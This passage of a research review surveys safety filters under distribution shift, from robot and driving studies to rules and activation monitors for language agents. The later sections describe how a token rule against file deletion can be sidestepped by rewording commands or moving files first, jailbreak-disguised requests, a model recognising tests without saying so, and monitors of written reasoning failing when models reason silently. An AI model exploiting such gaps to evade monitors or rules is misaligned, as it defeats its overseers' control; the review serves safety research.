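where $H$ is a measure of uncertainty (a variant of the entropy used earlier). If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, $u$ is zero. They agree that the result is unpredictable, perhaps because the process is noisy. If each network confidently predicts something different, $u$ is large, which suggests that the training data didn't settle the answer.

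The filter then treats excessive disagreement as a failure. If $\ell(z)$ is the original safety score, which is negative for known failures, the new score is

$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the disagreement threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. The rest of the method is the latent safety filter described earlier. Because that filter looks ahead, the robot learns to turn back before it reaches a situation its model can't predict.

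To set $\epsilon$ in the block task below, the researchers recorded 100 more trajectories like those used in training. For each one, they found the disagreement level that only 5% of its steps exceeded. They set $\epsilon$ to the 96th smallest of these levels. A new trajectory of the same kind then has at least a 95% chance of staying below $\epsilon$ in at least 95% of its steps. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar ones.

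The researchers compared filters with and without the disagreement term in three tasks. A simulated car had to avoid a circular obstacle, and its training data contained 1,000 careful drives and only 50 random ones. A simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. A real arm played Jenga, and they replayed 50 action sequences that had each toppled the tower before.

| Result | Ordinary latent filter | With disagreement term |
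|---|---|---|
| Car: unsafe states classed as safe | 30% | 5% |
| Car: stayed safe from 181 difficult starts | 63% | 82% |
| Blocks: runs that failed | 30% | 20% |
| Blocks: runs that ran out of time | 1% | 8% |
| Jenga: tower fell | 82% | 8% |

The Jenga result is striking, especially since the researchers had given the ordinary filter a stricter safety threshold to help it. The drawback of caution is clearer in the block task, where the new filter overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the ordinary one, and more runs ended without success or failure. Even so, the share of runs that succeeded safely rose from 68% to 72%. When the researchers used a cruder measure that doesn't separate disagreement from noise, the failure rate was 18%, but 28% of runs timed out and only 54% succeeded.

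This study tests what happens when a robot encounters states and actions that are missing from its training data. The variables form a generic learned latent vector, and the study doesn't claim that any of them is causal. Both filters used the same data, so the improvement comes from the disagreement term. More data could also have closed the gap, since both car filters classified states with 97% accuracy (averaged over safe and unsafe states) when trained on 500 random drives instead of 50.

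Seo and colleagues also looked at changes in appearance. Their robot halts and waits for a person if even the fallback action causes too much disagreement. When the target block in the Jenga task was a different colour, disagreement stayed low and the filter kept working. In a much less familiar scene, the robot halted. These are individual demonstrations without a failure count, and the paper's main method assumes that no visual distractions appear. Low disagreement also doesn't show that a prediction is right, because all the networks learned from the same data and could make the same error in estimating the distance to a blue vest.

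### Hidden changes in how objects move

A robot may also face conditions its camera can't detect, such as how much oil is on a spatula. The disagreement term isn't meant for this case, because the networks may all predict that an egg could either slide gently or flip over. The filter then uses the expected outcome, which can hide the possibility of a flip.

Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, instead plan for the worst plausible outcome. Around each predicted distribution of next latent vectors, they define a set of similar distributions and remove those that lead to unrealistic states. They use held-out data to decide how large the set should be. The robot then picks the action whose worst outcome within the set is best:

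$$\min_a\ \max_{f\in\mathcal F(z,a)}\ \mathbb{E}_{z'\sim f}\big[J(z')\big],$$

where $J$ measures how bad the next state is and $\mathcal F(z,a)$ is the set of plausible distributions. If the set is too small, the robot overlooks real dangers. If it is too large, the planner finds imaginary disasters and refuses safe actions.

On a real robot arm, the method reduced the safety filter's failure rate from 44% to 13%. As in the Jenga study, the latent vector is generic, and the gain comes from how the filter uses its predictions. The method learns the range of plausible outcomes from data, so it should help most with conditions that vary during training. If every training run used a dry spatula, that range might not include the effects of oil.

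### The right variable on the wrong patient

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) describes a diabetes testbed in which an agent recommends insulin doses and food to a simulated patient. The agent receives 14 measurements derived from glucose readings, active insulin and recent meals, so it doesn't have to learn what the important variables are. Blood glucose should stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL, because low levels are acutely dangerous and high ones do damage over time.

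They trained eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, each on a single simulated patient per group. The groups covered three age ranges and three treatment settings: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. They then tested each policy on nine other patients, who differed in hidden traits such as how strongly they responded to insulin. The tests also lasted seven simulated days, up from one day in training.

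The researchers wanted glucose to stay in the target range more than 80% of the time, with a score below 5 on a clinical risk index. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients, but all seven missed both on the new patients. Their time in range fell from 83–89% to 74–78%, and their risk scores rose from 3.3–4.8 to 5.7–6.6. The remaining algorithm, PCPO, performed badly on both groups.

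This seriously challenges the idea that choosing the right variables is enough. "Keep glucose between 70 and 180" meant the same thing for every patient, and the agent could read glucose directly. But the policies had learned how a dose of insulin affects one patient, and the same dose affected another patient differently.

To correct for this, the researchers added a shield that forecasts each new patient's glucose. Its forecasting model contains several learned patterns of how glucose can change. It combines them with weights $w$ that it fits to the patient's own recent data:

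$$w^* = \arg\min_w\ \lVert Gw-y\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

Here $G$ holds the changes that each pattern predicts, $y$ holds the changes that actually occurred, and $\lambda$ penalizes extreme weights. The shield pairs each of the policy's most likely doses with every meal option and forecasts the resulting glucose. It makes an action less likely if predicted glucose falls below 80 or rises too high. When current glucose is below 60, the shield skips the forecast, recommends carbohydrates and blocks insulin. The researchers also turned the forecasts off between 60 and 80, because small errors in that range caused repeated overcorrections.

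The gap between 80 and 70 is a safety margin, like the 0.2 metres allowed earlier for errors in distance. It works only if the forecast rarely overestimates glucose by more than 10, which isn't guaranteed for an unusual patient. The policy can also still choose a risky action, because the shield only makes such actions less likely.

The table shows the time in range without and with the shield for three of the algorithms. PPO-Lag uses the rising cost penalty described at the start, and CPO limits each policy update so that the estimated cost stays acceptable.

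| Patients | PPO-Lag | CPO | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, pump | 78% → 86% | 81% → 86% | 35% → 35% |
| Type 2, pump | 79% → 93% | 82% → 95% | 42% → 44% |
| Type 2, no pump | 77% → 82% | 75% → 80% | 42% → 45% |

The forecasting shield helped most policies, but it can't do much for PCPO because it chooses among the actions the policy already favours. A simpler shield with fixed rules sometimes did better with poor policies like these, but it often made good ones worse by correcting high glucose so strongly that the patient needed food, which raised glucose again. In type 2 patients without a pump, the forecasting shield also made glucose fluctuate more with PPO-Lag and two other algorithms, although average results improved.

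The change tested here is mainly in how the patient's body works. The researchers supplied the variables, which are measurements that people can act on, so this is close to the version of the ideal comparison that uses the true state. The same variables were available with and without the shield, so the gain comes from predicting what an action will do. The fixed-rule shield also used glucose and active insulin but had weaker results, which supports this explanation. However, all the patients were simulated, and Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal could invalidate the forecasts.

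### A causal representation in denser traffic

Only one of these studies uses an explicitly causal representation and also measures safety cost after the environment changes. *Safety-aware Causal Representation for Trustworthy Offline Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presents FUSION, a driving system that learns from 2,000 recorded drives in a simulator. Its inputs are the car's own state, laser distance readings and a map-like view from above, so it doesn't have to find other vehicles in camera images.

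FUSION has two main parts. One is a causal world model, a network that predicts each part of the next state, the reward, the safety cost and the action from earlier values. The researchers read its causal links from the network's attention weights, which show how much each prediction draws on each earlier value. The other part shapes the encoder so that two situations get similar representations if they have similar consequences. It measures the difference between them as

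$$|r_1-r_2| + \lambda\,|c_1-c_2| + \gamma\,W_2(\hat p_1,\hat p_2),$$

averaged over the policy's actions. Here $r$ is the reward, $c$ the safety cost, and $W_2$ the distance between the predicted distributions of next states. A change in the colour of a lorry should make no difference under this measure, while a change that makes a crash more likely should.

The paper tests two kinds of mismatch. First, the recorded drivers were imperfect, so copying them wasn't safe. With traffic as in the recordings, FUSION had a cost of 0.52, below the limit of 1 per drive, and reached its destination in 90% of drives, compared with 0.89 and 79% for the best competing method. The second test made traffic 1.5 times denser than in the recordings. The paper calls this a change in dynamics, but it also resembles the Christmas rush described earlier, in which crowded situations become more common.

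| Method, in denser traffic | Safety cost | Drives completed |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag, reinforcement learning with a cost limit | 6.22 | 39% |
| BNN, imitation that accounts for uncertainty | 19.16 | 59% |
| ICIL, imitation with causal features | 7.29 | 32% |
| CPQ, reinforcement learning that penalises cost | 0.71 | 0% |
| FUSION | 0.90 | 82% |
| FUSION without its causal world model | 0.60 | 24% |
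| FUSION without consequence-based similarity | 5.60 | 8% |

Safety cost alone is a poor measure because it doesn't show whether the vehicle completes its drive. With CPQ, the vehicle stayed close to the starting point and completed no drives. FUSION was the only method that met the cost limit and whose vehicle usually reached the destination.

In the last two rows, removing the causal world model lowered the cost, although the car then rarely completed a drive. Removing the similarity measure raised the cost to 5.60, far above the limit. The car's compliance therefore seems to come mostly from the similarity measure rather than the world model, which instead helped it complete drives. This fits the earlier advice to build a constraint's representation from its own cost.

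Even this conclusion is tentative. A collision or leaving the road adds 1 to the cost and ends the drive, so most of a cost of 5.60 must come from speeding, which a car can avoid without understanding the traffic around it. The test of the world model also can't isolate the benefit of causal structure, because it removed the predictions of reward, cost and future states all at once. That would require replacing the world model with one that makes the same predictions without causal structure.

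"Causal" is a weaker claim here than in the identifiability theorems. Attention weights show which inputs a network uses, and a network can use a misleading correlation. Lin and colleagues did not check whether changing one variable in the simulator had the effects the weights suggest. ICIL is also meant to find causal features that stay stable across environments, and it far exceeded the limit. But it learned by imitation without access to the cost signal, so its failure is weak evidence about causal features in general.

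### How the kinds of change compare

This table shows where each experiment would fit in the ideal comparison:

| Rule written over | No change | World looks different | Different states occur | World works differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Maze, roughly | Racing images, predictions only | Empty | Empty |
| Ordinary latent vector | Maze | Racing images, predictions only | Car, blocks and Jenga | Hidden disturbances |
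| Causal latent variables | Empty | Empty | Denser traffic, in part | Empty |
| True state or given measurements | Maze | Empty | Empty | Diabetes |

The pixel entry for the maze is approximate because the separate safety encoder resembles an end-to-end classifier. The traffic entry is generous because FUSION started from processed inputs and nobody verified its causal links. The studies also used different tasks and definitions of failure, so readers cannot rank the representations by comparing entries in a column.

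Which remedy worked best depended on how the environment changed. When the robot met unfamiliar states, avoiding actions whose results the model couldn't predict helped. When objects or bodies behaved differently, forecasting again from recent data or planning for a worse outcome helped. None of these remedies requires causal variables, but all of them depend on the relevant information reaching the filter. The wax experiment by Kim and colleagues shows what can happen when the filter doesn't receive that information.

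The argument for causal variables is strongest for changes in appearance, but there is the least evidence about these changes. No study covered here measures how often an agent violates a rule about distance after the colours change.

The maze would be a good place to start. It already covers much of the comparison, and researchers can move its block independently of everything else, which is the kind of intervention causal methods require. They could train one more encoder on those interventions, paint the block a new colour, and rerun the tests.

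## Rules for language agents: tokens against internal features

Agents that work with text instead of camera images raise the same question. A *language agent* is a language model connected to software that runs the commands it writes. Its observations are strings of *tokens*, the words and word fragments that the model reads and writes. Suppose the warehouse company uses such an agent to tidy a server. The agent may delete anything in a folder called `scratch` but nothing outside that folder, where the company keeps its stock records.

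A *token rule* blocks any command whose text contains `rm`, the usual Linux command for removing files, unless the command names a file in the `scratch` folder. An *effect rule* blocks any command that would remove a file outside `scratch`, whatever its wording. An *activation rule* blocks a command if the numbers the language model computes internally while writing it indicate that the model is about to delete something outside `scratch`.

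| What the agent writes | Token rule | Effect rule | Activation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm ../records/june.csv` | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| `os.remove("../records/june.csv")` | Allows it | Blocks it | Blocks it, if the rule tracks deletion |
| `man rm`, which only displays a manual page | Blocks it | Allows it | Allows it, if the rule tracks deletion |

The second row is the first one rewritten in Python. The agent may simply be writing a Python script, with no intent to evade the rule. The engineers can add `os.remove` to the blocked words, but there are dozens of other ways to delete a file. The token rule has the same weakness as the orange-patch rule, because both depend on how a hazard usually looks.

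### Effects that a program can read directly

The warehouse robot had to infer distance from pixels, but a server's operating system already has an exact list of files. Both deletion commands above end in the same kind of request to the operating system. If the agent's account has no permission to change the `records` folder, the system rejects the request however the agent wrote the command. Many digital rules can be enforced this way without an encoder, which avoids the risk of relying on the wrong learned variable.

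The engineers still have to choose the right effect. An agent can empty a file without deleting it. It can also move `june.csv` into `scratch` and delete it there, so a rule that checks only where deletions happen finds nothing wrong. To catch both, let $F$ be the set of all files outside `scratch`, each paired with its contents. The engineers can require that

$$F_{\text{before}} \subseteq F_{\text{after}} .$$

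This also blocks every legitimate edit to the stock records, so it suits an agent that tidies up but not one that updates the stock count.

Rules about what an agent *causes* are also easier to check on a server than in a real warehouse. Engineers can copy a server, run the command in one copy and nothing in the other, and compare the results. In a warehouse, nobody can run both the action and the default. If another program was going to delete `june.csv` anyway, the file disappears from both copies of the server, so the agent isn't blamed for it.

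The comparison misses effects that occur outside the copy or happen later. For example, the agent might email a colleague to ask for the records to be deleted, or write a script that runs next week. The physical world usually can't be copied for experiments, so an agent acting there needs a model that predicts the effects of its actions.

In *Language Agents Meet Causality*, Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues (2024) give a language model such a predictor. They train a causal world model with BISCUIT, the method described earlier that learns from an agent's own actions, and link its variables to phrases in ordinary language. The language model proposes an action in words, and the world model predicts and describes the next state. In simulated environments, this worked better than using the language model alone, especially for long plans. An effect rule over the predicted state would treat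 "switch off the lamp" and "put the lamp out" alike. But the experiments tested predictions and plans rather than constraints, and an error in the predicted state would make a rule give the wrong result, just as an encoder error does.

### Variables inside the language model

Some rules depend on things that no operating system records. For example, "Do not help a user who intends to harm someone" depends on the user's intent, but a chemistry student and a poisoner may type the same question and receive the same answer. To enforce such a rule, engineers need a learned variable for intent, which they could look for inside the language model.

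At each token, every layer of the model produces a vector $h$ of numbers called *activations*, often several thousand of them. A *linear probe* turns this vector into a single score,

$$w^\top h + b,$$

where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on examples that people have labelled, such as harmful and harmless requests. A probe is therefore close to the labelled distance estimate in the warehouse.

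A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. Its encoder $\phi$ turns $h$ into a much longer list of numbers, called *features*, and its decoder $\psi$ reconstructs $h$ from them. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h-\psi(\phi(h))\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\phi(h)\rVert_1\big].$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the total size of the features, which pushes most of them to zero for any given token. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one concept. Someone still has to identify that concept, usually by reading the passages that activate the feature most strongly.

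Sparse autoencoders seemed promising for rules that have to keep working when the environment changes. A probe can use thousands of activations and may pick up accidental patterns. A classifier that uses only a few features, each with a clear meaning, should be less likely to do so.

### A test with unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight language model. Their training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. They disguised some of the harmful requests with *jailbreaks*, wordings designed to make a model do what it would normally refuse. They also put harmful-looking text into innocent tasks, such as counting the words in it. They labeled each request by what the user wanted, not by whether the model complied.

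The test under shift used new sources for the requests, the jailbreaks and the innocent tasks. The new tasks included listing synonyms for words in the text. The training set had 4,046 examples and the shifted test had 3,850.

Each classifier's score, its AUROC, is the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the shifted data. The best single feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training set. About 20 features together did nearly as well as the probe on familiar data, but clearly worse after the shift. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

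To see whether the autoencoder had lost information, the researchers also trained linear probes on its reconstructions of the activations. Their AUROC was 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the original activations on familiar test data, and 0.048 lower on the shifted data. At the resulting AUROC of about 0.95 on the shifted data, the reconstruction probes put roughly one pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with one in 1,000 for the original probe. Engineers who tested only on familiar requests would have concluded that the missing information hardly mattered.

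Despite this result, probes can probably still learn misleading cues. In an early version of the data, only the harmless requests contained questions, so a question mark was enough to identify them. The researchers noticed this because one of the most useful autoencoder features responded to question marks, and they then cleaned the data for both methods. Without that step, the linear probe would presumably have learned the punctuation too, and its performance would have dropped more under the shift.

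A score of 0.999 also shows little about how the probe would perform under a harder shift, and it doesn't show where to set the alarm threshold. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a threshold catches 99% of those while flagging 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, the probe flags 99 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about 1% of the flagged requests are harmful, which is good enough for choosing requests to examine more closely but not for refusing them outright.

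### Other tests of probes, features and neurons

The comparison agrees with most other work. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the two approaches on many datasets and under several difficult conditions, including scarce data and wrong labels. Ordinary logistic regression did better on average under each condition, although autoencoder features sometimes won on individual datasets. Simpler tools could also find flaws in the datasets. However, an Anthropic team reported that autoencoder features were slightly better at detecting biological misuse, using a method that combined evidence from the whole prompt.

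Smith and colleagues consider several explanations for the weakness of sparse autoencoders. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The autoencoder may have missed the relevant concepts, or it may represent misleading cues as clearly as real ones. This last possibility undermines the original argument, because a short list of clear features offers no protection if it includes a misleading one, such as "ends with a question mark".

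*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that autoencoders miss concepts. On artificial data built from known features, the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. They may do better or worse on real language models, but nobody can check because nobody has a list of those models' true features.

Some researchers now doubt that a learned dictionary is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the model's own neurons are mostly understandable. After ordinary improvements to the design of an image model, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that this extends to networks in general.

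In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks. They picked the neurons by what activates them and what they add to the model's output, without training a detector. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. The comparison with keyword search is the most direct one here between an internal variable and a token rule.

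None of these studies tested the file-deletion rule. A detector of harmful requests classifies what a user wrote, but the activation rule has to detect what the agent is about to do, perhaps after hours of work and thousands of commands.

### What a probe result allows engineers to claim

Suppose a probe predicts correctly, in 99% of test cases, whether the agent is about to delete a file outside `scratch`. It is tempting to say that the engineers have found the model's "deletion variable". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain why this goes too far. They sort claims about a model's internals into three levels, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one before. Applied to deletion, they are:

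| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| These activations predict deletion | Labelled examples | Whether the model uses them to decide |
| Changing them changes how often the agent deletes files | Experiments that alter the activations | Whether other mechanisms do the same, and whether the effect holds for new prompts |
| In this particular run, changing them would have prevented the deletion | A causal model that states what stays fixed | Whether the same is true of any other run |

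The first two levels differ in the same way as observing and intervening, discussed earlier. The model might represent "this file is outside `scratch`" because the conversation mentioned it, and then choose its command without using that representation. A probe would find the variable, but setting it to zero wouldn't stop the deletion.

At the third level, a language model has an advantage over a warehouse because engineers can rerun the same prompt with altered activations. Joshi and colleagues do not settle when such a rerun shows what would have happened in the original run.

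They also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. Readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes". The researchers inferred the strength of each claim partly from its wording, so the finding is about language and doesn't show that half the results are wrong.

How much evidence an activation rule needs depends on what the rule does. According to Joshi and colleagues, a yes-or-no classifier works as long as the variables are recovered up to an *affine* map, meaning a linear mixture plus a constant. A labelled probe can undo this mixing, so it is unaffected by the rotation that broke the unlabelled distance rule earlier. Steering a model's behaviour requires recovering a block of related variables, and editing individual facts requires elementwise recovery. A rule that only raises an alarm therefore needs much less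 evidence than one that suppresses the model's tendency to delete.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose that researchers worry less about finding a model's true variables, and instead work on concrete problems and judge methods by measured results. The harmful-intent experiment is an example of this approach. The Google DeepMind team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority because of its results and similar findings by other groups, though its results would not have been enough on their own.

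Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test is evidence about other situations only if it rules out explanations that predict success on the test but failure elsewhere. For example, a probe that relies on question marks passes until the punctuation changes. They see the failures of autoencoder features when the data distribution shifts as a predictable result of training data that didn't determine which features to trust.

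Both positions support testing the file-deletion probe on reworded commands before using it. They differ about commands that no one has thought to test. For those, the theory suggests checking whether the wording varied independently of deletion in the training data. But the theory gave no guarantee for the linear probe either, and that probe still handled the new jailbreaks almost perfectly. Measured performance under realistic changes currently looks like the better guide, and the theory can help engineers decide which changes to try.

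### When any network can implement any algorithm

*Causal abstraction* is a stricter test of whether a model uses a variable. Researchers apply the same interventions to the network and to a simple algorithm, then check whether the two respond in the same way.

Here the algorithm could first compute $v$, which is 1 if the file is outside `scratch` and 0 if it isn't, and then refuse the request if $v=1$. The test works as follows:

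1. Give the network a *base* request, to delete `scratch/a.txt`, and a *source* request, to delete `records/june.csv`. Record the activations $h$ for each.
2. Use an invertible function $\phi$, the *alignment map*, to convert both sets of activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to represent $v$.
3. Copy those coordinates from the source to the base, convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$, and let the network continue.
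4. Check the output. The algorithm now has $v=1$ and refuses, even though the request names a file in `scratch`. The network should refuse too.

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps for which the network agrees with the algorithm. Researchers usually don't know $\phi$ in advance, so they train it to maximize this accuracy.

That training is where the trouble starts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, then under mild assumptions every algorithm for a task passes the test on every network that solves the task. The assumptions are:

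- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- Every output can be reached from some activations in each layer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network gives the right answers.

Roughly, the second assumption lets $\phi$ recover the exact input from the activations. The third ensures that, whatever output the algorithm requires after a swap, some activations will produce it. An unrestricted $\phi$ can then work like an enormous lookup table, matching the inputs it recovers to activations that produce the required output.

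The experiments went further than the theorem, because they included networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones learned to do this. With a flexible alignment map, the test gave near-perfect accuracy even for untrained models with random weights, so much of that accuracy must have come from the map itself.

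A flexible enough map can therefore "find" a deletion variable for the constraint even if the agent doesn't use that variable. The engineers would really have built a separate classifier on top of the activations. It might work well on familiar commands, but they would have no reason to expect it to follow the agent's own decision on new ones. The flaw resembles the circular interpretation of interventions that Jørgensen and colleagues analysed.

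One reply is that the theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it works for inputs it was not built for. Sutter and colleagues accept this and compare the map in their proof to extreme overfitting. But their experiments already measured accuracy on held-out examples, so an ordinary test set isn't strict enough. It would be better to test the map on examples of a different kind, such as new file names and programming languages.

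*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a philosophical version of the reply, arguing that the required translations look gerrymandered and must be very complex. This suggests limiting how complex $\phi$ may be. The most common limit is to allow only linear maps, and the theorem then no longer applies. In the task with the names, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only when the model had been fully trained. But networks seem to store some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss, and there is no agreed way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

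Linear maps turn out not to be safe either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe how such a map can join two unrelated directions in a network. Suppose one activation, $p$, is $+1$ if the user is polite and $-1$ if not, and nothing later in the network depends on it. Another, $s$, controls deletion, and the agent deletes the file if $s>0$. Both requests in a test have $s=-0.5$, so the agent deletes nothing in either case. Now let the alignment map rotate the two directions by 45 degrees:

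$$u=\frac{p+s}{\sqrt2},\qquad w=\frac{p-s}{\sqrt2}.$$

Copy $u$ from the polite request to the impolite one, keep $w$, and rotate back. The new value of $s$ is

$$\frac{u_{\text{polite}}-w_{\text{impolite}}}{\sqrt2}=\frac{(1-0.5)-(-1+0.5)}{2}=0.5 ,$$

so the agent deletes the file. It looks as if politeness controls deletion, although in normal operation it has no influence at all. The researchers found parasite features of this kind in trained language models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a real feature has to pass the swapping test, but that passing doesn't show a feature is real.

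Even a genuine abstraction can be too coarse for some rules. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) connects causal abstraction to the block recovery described earlier. Each variable in the simple algorithm corresponds to its own block of the network's variables. As in the maze, block values that map to the same value in the algorithm form a fibre. If "delete the only copy" and "delete a duplicate" lie on the same fibre, no rule over the algorithm's variable can forbid one and permit the other.

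### Putting activations into words

Some newer tools translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in text and a second copy to reconstruct the vector from that description. Both copies improve through reinforcement learning that rewards accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the method to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

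A description such as "about to remove the stock records" would be convenient for a rule because engineers wouldn't have to choose the variable in advance. But training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truth, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code in which harmless-looking phrases carry the necessary information. Readable descriptions are still likely because both copies start out as ordinary language models. The researchers also checked their case studies with other methods. A rule that searched the descriptions for the word "delete" would have the same weakness as token rules, so another model would have to interpret each description.

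Related tools read out individual concepts instead of whole descriptions. In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report a new version of one such tool that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

These tools are becoming more necessary because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has similarly found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A rule over an agent's written reasoning is also a token rule, and it fails if the agent plans the deletion without writing the plan down.

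In the same statement, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work with nearer-term benefits. Lindsey writes that the decline of visible reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Training a natural language autoencoder does not guarantee that its descriptions are true, so monitors built on such tools are probably not yet reliable enough to serve as a main defence.

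On the file server, a monitor doesn't have to catch every planned deletion. If the agent's account can't change the `records` folder, a missed plan does no harm, and a detected one gives the engineers information about the agent that they wouldn't get from the refused request alone. File permissions can't enforce a rule against helping someone with harmful intent, so any violation the monitor misses can cause harm.
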